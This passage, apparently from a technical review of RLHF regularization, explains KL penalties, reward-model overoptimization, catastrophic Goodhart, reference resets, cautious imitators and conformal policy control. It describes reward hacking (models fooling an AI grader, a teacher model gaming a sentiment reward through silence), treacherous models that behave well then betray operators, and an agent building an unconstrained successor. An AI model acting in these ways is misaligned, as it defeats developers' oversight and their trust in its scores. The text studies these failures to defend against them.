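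Larger proxy models delayed the decline. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to get a similar result, so a KL limit tuned for one method doesn't carry over to the other.

Gao and colleagues found that, for a given KL divergence, policies trained with a penalty had higher *proxy* scores than policies trained without one, but their gold scores were no better. The penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping the training early. They warned that this could depend heavily on their training settings, which included PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that already discourages large steps away from the *recent* policy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of how to use predictive models safely, likewise concluded that explicit penalties often make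 little difference compared with stopping at a chosen KL threshold.

Similar curves appear even without a separate reward model. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It inverts the solution above, treating $\beta\ln(\pi/\rho)$ as the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score.

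#### How the useful budget grows with data

Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model responses as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. Only a fraction $p$ of all responses suit any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, they prove that

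$$\text{true gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit applies because $K$ nats of selection can raise the average of a normal variable by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The second applies because there is no evidence for preferring a response that never appeared in a comparison, and $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses. Past a budget of about $\ln(pM)$, more optimization is wasted or harmful. A hundred times as much data raises the useful budget by only about 4.6 nats.

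They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With their smallest proxy model, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward and $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so that experiment barely distinguishes them. The square root fit better with the larger proxies. Growth proportional to $M$ fit badly in every case. These tests selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and used no human judgments, so the law still needs to be tested in ordinary training.

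Several nats may suit average quality, but, as the earlier event bounds showed, such a budget can make a rare disaster common.

### When a tiny divergence is enough

Gao's proxies failed as the policy moved away from the reference. Kwa and colleagues proved that a proxy can also fail while the policy stays extremely close to it. The proxy reward is $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value of a reply and $X$ is the reward model's error. The result depends on how often huge errors occur. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$.

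If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, then for any target, however high, and any KL budget above zero, however small, some policy beats the target within the budget. The proof picks a threshold $t$ and raises the chance of a reward above $t$ to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average proxy reward. If the original chance was $F(t)$, the cost is about

$$\frac ct\,\ln\frac{1}{F(t)},$$

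which goes to zero as $t$ grows, because under a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$.

Here are the costs of adding at least about 10 to the average proxy reward, for a heavy tail with $F(t)=t^{-3}$ and a light one with $F(t)=e^{-t}$:

| Size of the extreme reward | How often the policy gets it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 reply in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
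| 1,000,000 | 1 reply in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the second row, the assistant matches its user in nearly every reply, so its true value hardly changes while its proxy reward rises sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. Under a heavy tail, $Z$ in the solution formula is infinite for every $\beta$, so no penalty of this kind is large enough to give the objective a finite maximum.

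If the reward model's error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. This can fail when the error is not independent. Suppose the reward model scores good and bad replies perfectly and makes errors only on mediocre ones. Even if those errors are normally distributed and average zero, the highest scores will go to overrated mediocre replies when the errors vary more than true quality does.

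Kwa and colleagues then looked at two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model called Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random strings were too. Kwa and colleagues also searched for strings that Starling overrated. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but the chat model would almost never write it. Using it in 1% of replies would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

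So these reward models looked light-tailed, though the search can't rule out worse strings. Since Gao's curves fell anyway, Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in real reward models depend on true quality. They conclude that the KL penalty can't fully explain why training on human preferences works as well as it does. Heavy tails seem more likely for rewards taken from the world, such as trading profits. Capping the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but a trading agent whose losses are capped has no reason to avoid a ruinous one.

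### Chi-squared penalties

The two policies in the heavy-tail table have chi-squared divergences of about 100,000 and 100 million, so a chi-squared penalty is larger for the more extreme policy. If the proxy reward has finite variance, capping the chi-squared divergence always limits the possible gain.

Huang and colleagues built such a penalty into DPO by combining it with KL. Let $z=\pi/\rho$ be an action's likelihood ratio. DPO treats $\beta\ln z$ as the reward, while their method, χPO, in effect uses $\beta(z+\ln z)$. The extra $z$ matters little for small changes but dominates for large ones. In the false-reply example with $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy under the combined penalty gives false replies 0.9% of the time instead of 96%. A useful reply that the user already writes 10% of the time and that earns one extra point can still rise to 72%. With KL alone, it would rise to nearly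 100%, so the combined penalty also prevents some improvement.

χPO is guaranteed to compete with a better policy given enough preference data, and the amount it needs is proportional to that policy's average likelihood ratio to the reference. Methods that use only KL can need enough data to cover every policy the model could learn, including ones that exploit the reward model.

The experimental evidence is weaker than the theory. In the language-model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, the reference scored 16.37 on true reward, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the spread between KL runs, though chi-squared varied less from run to run. When they penalized action distributions in their four other environments, chi-squared did slightly better than KL in one and slightly worse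 in three. Using a penalty at all mattered far more than which of the two they used.

### Keeping, dropping and moving the reference

Most training on human preferences keeps the KL penalty, but among published recipes for mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, some keep it and others don't. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 recipes for GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open models, left it out, partly because it slows training. The 2025 recipe for Kimi, another open model, kept it to make training more stable.

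Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the frozen reference with the current model, which is called a *reference reset*. Resets were originally meant to stop the penalty from outweighing the reward late in training, but they considerably weaken the constraint keeping the model near the original reference. Each round of training to the optimum multiplies each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so $i$ rounds give the same result as one round with a penalty of $\beta/i$. With $\beta=0.5$, the email assistant lies in 0.7% of replies after one round and 96% after five. A developer who monitored only the distance from the latest reference could easily miss this increase.

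In practice, resets have improved results. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, and a gold reward model compared the summaries with reference summaries:

| Model | Fixed reference: win rate | With resets: win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Lowering $\beta$ alone did not match the resets, so the weaker anchor can't explain the gain. Ackermann and colleagues think the gain comes from *flatness*. If a small change to the model's weights would sharply lower its reward, that reward probably comes from a quirk of the reward model. Long training between resets let the model reach flatter regions, where the reward model was also more accurate.

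Another approach uses two references at once. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) penalizes distance from both the original model, with weight $\alpha$, and the current one, with weight $1-\alpha$. This is equivalent to using a single reference proportional to $\rho^{\alpha}\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$, which changes with the current policy $\pi_t$ but always includes the original $\rho$. If the process runs until the policy stops changing, it ends at the ordinary solution with a penalty of $\alpha\beta$. For example, $\beta=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.4$ lead to 13% false replies, the same as the ordinary solution at $\beta=0.2$. On a test of helpfulness, an AI judge preferred the trained model to the original 80.9% of the time with standard PPO and up to 90.4% with two references.

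Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave out the penalty and adjust the reward instead. Their method assumes the reward model's scores could be off by a limited amount, and limits how far the policy could fall short of the best policy under the corrected scores. It reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO (a widely used training algorithm) and 1.20 for PPO. The method uses KL divergence only to measure drift, which helps set how much error to guard against.

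#### Penalizing steepness instead of distance

If flatness is what helps, a developer can train for it directly with *gradient regularization*. This method subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the expected reward changes with the model's weights. It does not limit distance from the reference. In Ackermann and colleagues' tests on general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model beat reference answers 59.2% of the time with gradient regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty, 49.2% with resets and 44.2% with none of these.

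Their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, help to explain why practice has split. In one version, a rule checked the answer. In the other, a small AI model saw the correct answer and graded the response. The table gives true accuracy on test problems:

| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | AI judge, 0.5B model | AI judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
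| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When a rule determined the reward, the KL penalty did not help the larger model and held the smaller one back. When the reward came from a judge that could be fooled, training the larger model without the penalty destroyed nearly all of its ability to get the right answer. Dropping the KL penalty therefore looks reasonable when the reward is hard to exploit, but reckless otherwise unless something else replaces it.

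All of these models are small, and the theory behind gradient regularization assumes continuous actions, whereas text is discrete. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a reward model could have a broad, flat region where it is wrong, and their method might lead the trained model into it. The method may protect a proxy well, but it isn't a reference standard, because nothing in it keeps the assistant's behavior close to its user's.

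### What the penalty is good for, and signs that it has failed

Developers now use the KL term mostly to keep training stable and to preserve what the model already does well. He et al. list two purposes for it, retaining the reference's knowledge and preventing reward hacking. Korbak et al. credit it with preserving fluency and variety. (A later section covers how it limits new capability.) It should also help keep a model's written reasoning readable, because the reference gives garbled text a low probability, but a large enough reward for garbled reasoning would outweigh the penalty. It is weaker as a safety measure, because the developer can't tell whether the penalty is large enough without knowing how much the proxy overrates the worst actions.

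The clearest sign of failure is a proxy reward that keeps rising while an independent measure of quality falls. That measure must not be used in training, or it becomes another proxy. In the GSM8K runs, the AI judge's scores climbed steeply after true accuracy had peaked, and the model's answers filled with stray brackets and invented HTML tags. The size of the gradient jumped as this began, so developers can use it as a warning sign without a second judge.

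An average can hide the problem even when the reward is a simple rule. On a harder set of mathematics problems, a model trained without a penalty kept improving on the easiest questions after step 250, while its accuracy on the hardest group fell from 15.2% to 14.3%.

A low KL divergence is weak evidence that a policy behaves acceptably. At $\beta=0.2$, the email assistant's divergence from its user is only half a nat, but it lies in 13% of replies, about 130 times as often as the user. The company can look for such lies by sampling a few thousand of the assistant's replies, computing each one's likelihood ratio to the reference, and having someone read those with the highest ratios. The lies at $\beta=0.2$ would fill the top of that list. At $\beta=0.5$, lies would be only about seven times as likely as under the reference, and ordinary changes in wording could easily push them down the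 list.

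## When the reference is itself a learned imitation

The calculations in the last section used the user's own probabilities for honest and false replies, but no developer has those probabilities. In a real training run, the frozen reference is a network that learned to imitate people. An assistant can stay very close to that network without staying close to any of the people the network learned from.

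Cohen and colleagues prove this in two lines in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. Suppose the user never empties her mailbox, an imitator trained on her mail does so with probability 0.001, and the assistant copies the imitator exactly. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{user}\,\|\,\text{imitator})=\ln\tfrac{1}{0.999}\approx 0.001,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\text{assistant}\,\|\,\text{imitator})=0,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\text{assistant}\,\|\,\text{user})=\infty.$$

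Ordinary distances obey the *triangle inequality*, so two points that are both very near a third must be near each other. KL divergence doesn't obey it. The assistant can also go much further than the imitator. Since $\ln 1000\approx 6.9$, a budget of 7 nats lets it empty the mailbox every time.

Behavior cloning reduces only the first of those three numbers. More data would lower the imitator's 0.001 in situations like those in the record, but the paper's main theorem is about situations the record doesn't cover.

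### Simple behavior in new situations

Someone who has watched the user for ten years still doesn't know what she would do on the first day under a new owner. A careful imitator doesn't know either, so it has to give some probability to many things she would never do, especially simple ones. An optimizer can wait for such an unfamiliar day and then switch to a simple policy that scores very well. The switch adds to its KL divergence from the imitator only once, and the optimizer can then follow that policy indefinitely.

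Here, "simple" means having low *Kolmogorov complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it in some fixed programming language. For an event such as "message number 100,000 has arrived", it is the length of the shortest program that takes a history as input and outputs whether the event has happened.

The imitator in the theorem, written $\xi$, is an idealization called *Solomonoff induction*. It gives every program that could be generating the user's actions a starting weight of $2^{-\text{length}}$, so shorter programs count for more. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule as the user acts, and predicts with the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

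Let $U$ be the proxy score, $h$ the history so far, and $E$ an event that has just happened for the first time. Let $v$ be any score below the best that the agent could expect from this point. Then there is a policy $\pi$ that expects to score more than $v$ and satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)<\big[K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi(h))+d\big]\ln 2\ \text{ nats}.$$

The constant $d$ is the length of some general-purpose code for planning and updating beliefs. The third term appears because the search for a policy that beats $v$ needs the number $v\,\xi(h)$ as an input, and choosing $v$ well can make that number short. (The published statement divides by $\ln 2$ where the proof multiplies, so the printed bound is about twice as loose but still true.)

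The proof takes any program in the imitator's mixture and adds an instruction to behave as before until $E$ happens and then maximize $U$. If the addition takes $\Delta$ bits, the new program starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the old one. The two make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so earlier data cannot change that ratio. When $E$ happens, programs that predict maximizing therefore hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. A policy that maximizes $U$ is then at most $2^\Delta$ times as likely as the imitator to produce any sequence of actions, so the divergence is at most $\Delta\ln 2$.

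If $\Delta$ is 200 bits, the switch uses about 139 nats. Sampling from the imitator would almost never produce this behavior, so the imitator would look safe on its own. But if the assistant has a lifetime budget of 0.2 nats per message and copies the imitator while it waits, it can make the switch after about 700 messages, or two weeks of mail.

The amount of human data doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps only by using up simple unprecedented events, and it does so extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, the arrival of message number one trillion will be unprecedented, yet a very short program can recognize it. They compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous datasets and still keep running into new road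 conditions.

The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy exists within the budget, not that training will find it. The result is a concern only where near-maximal scores require bad behavior, but that is the case that worries people enough to add a penalty. A tight enough budget still works. Twenty nats over a whole lifetime, for example, is only 29 bits, less than four characters of ordinary text. But training the imitator on more data doesn't let a developer relax the budget much.

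### A teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a language model, since real networks aren't Solomonoff inductors. In their experiment, described earlier, one model played a teacher. The base version of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, played the student and was also the reference for the teacher. A small classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment. An empty reply counted as neutral and gave a reward of 0.5. Since the conversation ended at 256 tokens, shorter messages left room for more replies and more reward.

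They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but couldn't make it work. Once the teacher found a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when the penalty was large enough to prevent that, the teacher never learned anything. So they built the teacher's network to take a total KL budget as an input and stay within it. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because its teacher earned much less reward than the others.

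With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher stopped saying anything, and so did the student. The teacher then used more of its budget to switch from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. Ten nats weren't enough for the change in spacing, and the teacher only partly succeeded in keeping the student silent. Longer conversations didn't help because blank turns become likely under Mixtral after the first few, so the extra length only added turns after the switch to silence.

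GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

That judge is weak by current standards, but the margins are wide, and even a weak judge can detect that a teacher has stopped talking.

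If the teacher was also within 10 nats of real people, people would have to produce conversations like these roughly once in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that so many human teachers would repeatedly answer remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with nothing. If they are right, the teacher was close to the model and far from the humans, as in the two-line example. But they didn't measure the human rate, and the web has many broken transcripts where names have no text after them, so they might be too confident.

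The experiment supports part of the theory. A small initial deviation was enough to make the reference predict simple, inhuman behavior, which the policy could then continue with almost no further deviation. However, the theorem relies on high-scoring policies being simple because "maximize the score" is a short instruction, and silence is simple for other reasons. Mixtral is also not an explicit Bayesian, and nothing dangerous happened. Nobody appears to have published a replication, though one would be worth doing with a current model and a more sensible reward.

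Developers can look for this failure in training runs by plotting the divergence from the reference policy at each token. A burst near the start of an episode, followed by almost none while the behavior stays strange, suggests that the model diverged briefly to start a pattern that the reference policy then expected to continue. A reader of the paper on LessWrong compared the result to adversarial images, which fool a classifier through tiny changes, and suggested also checking whether a summary of the conversation looks normal. A summary of mutual silence probably wouldn't, but the reader noted that this would need testing.

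### Asking when plausible models disagree

The proposed repair changes the reference but not the penalty. It uses the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the user gives it. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the user.

To decide which models are plausible, rank them by their current weight. A model stays in the plausible set $\mathcal{M}^\alpha$ if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. After history $h$, the imitator takes action $a$ with probability

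$$\pi_\alpha(a\mid h)=\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\alpha}\nu(a\mid h),\qquad\text{and asks with probability}\qquad \theta(h)=1-\sum_a\pi_\alpha(a\mid h).$$

Suppose two models of the user remain. Model A has 90% of the weight, but model B is correct, and she never deletes this kind of message:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Weighted average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.790 | 0.70 |
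| Leave | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.201 | 0.19 |
| Delete | 0.01 | 0 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Ask the user | | | | 0.11 |

The ordinary Bayesian imitator deletes the message 0.9% of the time, and an optimizer could exploit that. The cautious imitator never deletes it and asks the user 11% of the time. It behaves this way only if $\alpha$ is low enough. Model B easily qualifies when $\alpha$ is 0.01, but at 0.2 it no longer qualifies, and the cautious imitator copies model A, including its deletions.

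The copyright method of Vyas and colleagues also takes the smaller of two models' probabilities for each output, but then rescales them to sum to one. Here, the amount by which they fall short of one is instead the probability of asking a question.

#### Closeness to this imitator is closeness to the user

If the true model $\mu$ of the user is in the plausible set, the minimum can't exceed what $\mu$ gives, so $\pi_\alpha(a\mid h)\le\mu(a\mid h)$ for every action. A smaller reference probability makes the log-ratio larger, and therefore, for every policy $\pi$,

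$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)\le\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\alpha).$$

Any policy within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is also within 10 nats of the user, which the triangle inequality couldn't establish. If she never takes a particular action, no policy at a finite distance from the imitator takes it either. Cohen and colleagues describe the new rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do."

The true model stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its initial weight. If $w$ is one in a million and $\alpha$ is one in 100 million, this probability is at least 99%.

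The drawback is that disagreement uses up the budget. In the example, the imitator's probabilities for acting add up to only 0.89, so an assistant that must act on every such message is at least $\ln(1/0.89)\approx 0.12$ nats away from it. Over fifty such messages, this minimum adds up to 5.8 nats. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimizer decline to act too, ideally with a person available to take over.

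#### Bounds on bad events and on questions

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also bound how far the imitator diverges from the user when it runs by itself in a world that never resets. They assume that the world responds to an action the same way no matter who chose it. Conditional on the true model staying plausible, the total KL divergence from imitator to user over $t$ steps grows no faster than $t^{2/3}$, so the average per step goes to zero.

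With $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions, the questions satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\theta(h_t)^3\Big]\le s,\qquad s=\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

The imitator may go on asking forever, but more and more rarely. For a bad event that has probability $p$ over $t$ steps when the user acts throughout, set $S=t^2s$. The probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true model stays plausible is at most

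$$\frac{S}{\Big(\ln\frac{S}{27p}-3\ln\ln\big(1+(\tfrac{S}{27p})^{1/3}\big)\Big)^3}.$$

This bound goes to zero as $p$ does, but too slowly to be useful. With three actions, $w=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the bound for a day of fifty messages falls to 1% only if the user's own probability is around $10^{-25{,}000}$. The bound on questions is also too weak, since it allows the chance of asking to exceed 10% on about 756 billion messages.

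An imitator can do far better in practice than these bounds guarantee. In a toy test, a travel agent chose restaurant features for three clients, and the imitator started with about half a million possible models of the agent. Each client was in effect a distinguisher, and would quit if the recommendations so far were more than 100 times as likely under some other set of tastes as under the client's own. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked an average of 487 questions while handling about 12,300 requests, and no client quit. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this case is around $10^{50}$. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda don't know whether a better proof could tighten it.

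### Could the number of questions explode?

The cautious imitator is partly a defense against an agent that behaves well in training and betrays its operators later. If a treacherous model and an honest one are both plausible but predict different actions, the imitator asks a question instead of acting on the treacherous model alone. Michael Cohen presented the idea this way in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), and Christiano replied with a hard case.

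Suppose there are 1,000 models of the user, one of them right, and 1,000 risky decisions. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all 999 wrong models predict the same disastrous action. On each of the others, only one wrong model fails to predict the correct action. The imitator can't tell these cases apart, so it has to ask the user all 1,000 times. In general, the number of questions can grow in proportion to $1/w$, and Christiano thought $w$ for a real person was probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$.

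Cohen agreed and added that the bound he had proved was worse, but he found the case far-fetched. He argued that most wrong models would make mistakes early and on the same occasions, so one question would eliminate a large share of them, and the total number of questions would grow only with the logarithm of $1/w$. Christiano answered that a competent treacherous model would almost never make an early mistake, so early questions wouldn't eliminate it.

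Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, sketched a way to avoid depending on $w$ alone. The sketch assumes that the treacherous models' combined weight is at most $\varepsilon$ and the true model's is at least $\delta$. With two possible actions and predictable users, the imitator can act whenever one action leads the other by more than $\varepsilon$, because the treacherous models can't have produced that lead. Otherwise, it asks a question, which happens roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon)+\varepsilon/\delta$ times.

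Christiano accepted this for predictable users, but put significant probability on $\varepsilon/\delta$ being $2^{100}$ or more. The dispute therefore depends on whether treacherous models are much simpler than honest ones. Cohen's best guess was that treacherous models are slightly more complex, since they have to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. Nobody has measured the ratio, so relying on either guess seems premature.

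Asking people for help also has to be safe. If a million assistants encounter the same unusual event at once, they may all stop and wait for people who can't answer that many questions.

### Approximations

Nobody can run this imitator as defined, because it has to track an enormous collection of programs. Even limiting the collection to fast programs makes it computable only in principle. One commenter on Cohen's post thought most of the danger lies in the ways ordinary training differs from ideal Bayesian reasoning, which the theorems don't address.

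The guarantees also depend on realizability, which fails here too if the user's decisions depend partly on phone calls. Suppose every model in the collection deletes 1% of messages like this one, but she never does. The minimum across the models is then 1%, and because the models agree, the imitator sometimes deletes such messages without asking.

The natural approximation is to train a handful of networks separately, called an *ensemble*, and take the minimum over their outputs. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda cite experiments from 2019 in which an imitator became more robust by handing over control when its ensemble disagreed. Cohen and colleagues call ensembles a possible step in the right direction. But where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse ensembles without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant explanation of the data. Five networks with the same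 design and training text could easily make the same mistake. For example, if all five assign high probability to blank turns after earlier blank turns, taking the minimum will not rule out the silent teacher.

A second difficulty is that two good language models may word the same reply differently. If their probabilities overlap by 95% at each token, the chance that the assistant completes a 100-token reply without stopping to ask a question is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. It would stop to ask in about 99% of such replies, so it wouldn't save anyone time.

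Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a version that can run on existing models. It takes $k$ models and assumes that at least $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which:

1. Pick a model at random and draw a reply from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the $k$ models gives this reply.
3. Accept the reply with probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest divided by the average of all $k$.
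4. If it fails, try again, up to $R$ times in all, and then give no answer.

The chance of a harmful reply is at most $R$ times the average over the $s$ safest models. If three models out of five leak the salary file once in a million replies and $R$ is 10, the combination leaks it at most once in 100,000, even if the other two are malicious. The combination fails to answer more often when the models' outputs overlap less. With ten tries, a 20% chance of acceptance per try leaves 11% of prompts unanswered, and a 1% chance leaves 90%. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and that the bound covers one prompt at a time. The bound also compares the combination with the safest *models*, so it can still make a mistake that all the imitators share.

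Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the penalty and keep the idea of yielding in new situations. Their agent maximizes reward, and its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that a reward of $-L$ is possible, where $L$ is very large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. When its expected value falls to $-1$ or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor. They prove that if

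$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a certain constant $C$, the optimizing part of the agent never brings about $E$ until a mentor has done so. Simple firsts, which gave the optimizer its opening in the earlier theorem, are now the occasions on which it gives up control. But every additional bit of complexity in $E$ doubles the $L$ required, and the bound on how often the agent defers for safety grows in proportion to $L$.

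This agent isn't computable either, and nobody has tested an approximation. Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that it might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor who later took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

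## Setting the permitted distance from data

A company that has chosen a reference and a way of staying near it still has to set how far the AI may depart from it. The company can usually say how much harm it will tolerate, for example supplier complaints about no more than 5% of messages. But a KL penalty requires it to choose a coefficient $\beta$, and a quantilizer requires a fraction $q$, and it can't determine the complaint rate from either number alone.

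Developers mostly set the coefficient $\beta$ by trial and error. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found that values around 0.01 or 0.02 worked best, while 0 and 2 both gave poor results. A value chosen this way doesn't transfer well to other training runs. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), lowering $\beta$ badly hurt overall performance with a 13-billion-parameter reward model but improved it with a 70-billion-parameter one. Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, but someone still has to choose the target.

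Those developers were tuning for quality. Tuning to limit harm is more awkward, because the direct way to learn how much harm a setting causes is to run it. Picking the best-looking setting also introduces a bias, known as the *optimizer's curse*. Suppose a company accepts a complaint rate of up to 5% and tries 20 settings on 200 messages each. If every setting's true complaint rate is 6%, each has about a one-in-three chance of showing 5% or less, so at least one will almost certainly look acceptable.

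### Conformal policy control

Prinster and colleagues designed *conformal policy control* so that the user can state the tolerance directly. Conformal methods set a threshold using held-out data, and their guarantees don't require an accurate model of the world. This one relies on the fact that a developer knows exactly how a new policy's action probabilities differ from the old one's, even without knowing how suppliers will react. If $\ell(a)$ is the harm from action $a$, then

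$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_\rho\!\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}\,\ell(a)\right].$$

So the developer can estimate the new policy's harm from the old policy's log by giving each entry a weight equal to its likelihood ratio. The procedure is:

1. Log the actions of a policy $\rho$ whose harm is already within the tolerance, and mark each action that caused a violation. Set some of the log aside for calibration.
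2. Train a better-performing policy $\pi$ by any method.
3. For a cap $M$, define a compromise between the two policies, where $\psi(M)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi_M(a)=\frac{\min\{\pi(a),\,M\rho(a)\}}{\psi(M)}.$$

4. Weight each calibration entry by $w_i=\pi_M(a_i)/\rho(a_i)$. Add one imaginary entry with the worst possible harm $B$ and the largest weight $w_{\max}$ that any action could have, and compute the adjusted risk

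$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\ell_i+w_{\max}B}{\sum_i w_i+w_{\max}}.$$

5. Start from a very small cap, which reproduces $\rho$, and raise it until the adjusted risk exceeds the tolerance. Keep the last cap that passed.
6. In use, draw an action from $\pi$ and accept it with probability $\min\{1,M\rho(a)/\pi(a)\}$. Otherwise, draw again.

The imaginary entry stands for the assistant's next action, whose result nobody knows yet. The search starts at the safest cap because risk needn't rise steadily with the cap, and a chance dip in risk at a high cap could otherwise mislead the developer.

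#### A small case

Suppose the log covers 1,000 supplier messages. The user accepted 800 requests, left 190 messages in place and deleted 10. Suppliers complained about 8 of the acceptances and 5 of the deletions, or 1.3% of all messages. A new assistant, trained to clear the inbox quickly, would accept 60% of messages, leave 10% and delete 30%. The company tolerates complaints about 5% of messages.

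| Cap $M$ | Messages deleted | Estimated complaints | Adjusted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 4.1% | 4.8% |
| 6 | 7.9% | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| 30 (no constraint) | 30% | 15.6% | 18.1% |

The largest whole-number cap that passes is 5. At that cap, the software allows every acceptance and every decision to leave a message, but only one in six proposed deletions, so it rejects a quarter of all proposals. Deletions end up 6.7 times as common as the user's, rather than 5 times, because the remaining probabilities are scaled up to replace the rejected ones.

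A cap of 6 passes on the plain estimate but fails on the adjusted one. The gap between the two estimates shrinks with more data, so 10,000 messages in the same proportions would raise the exact limit from about 5.3 to 6.3. The log also supports a higher limit than a worst-case rule does. A quantilizer guarantees that harm rises by at most a factor of $1/q$, so keeping a 1.3% complaint rate below 5% would require a $q$ of at least 0.26, which limits the ratio to 3.8.

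#### What the theorem guarantees

Let $\varepsilon$ be the average relative change in the chosen cap when one log entry is swapped for another. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected harm is at most

$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\alpha$ is the tolerance. If $\alpha$ is 5%, $B$ is 1 and a swap changes the cap by 1% on average, the guaranteed limit is 5.95%. A small log can make the cap jumpy and the guarantee correspondingly loose.

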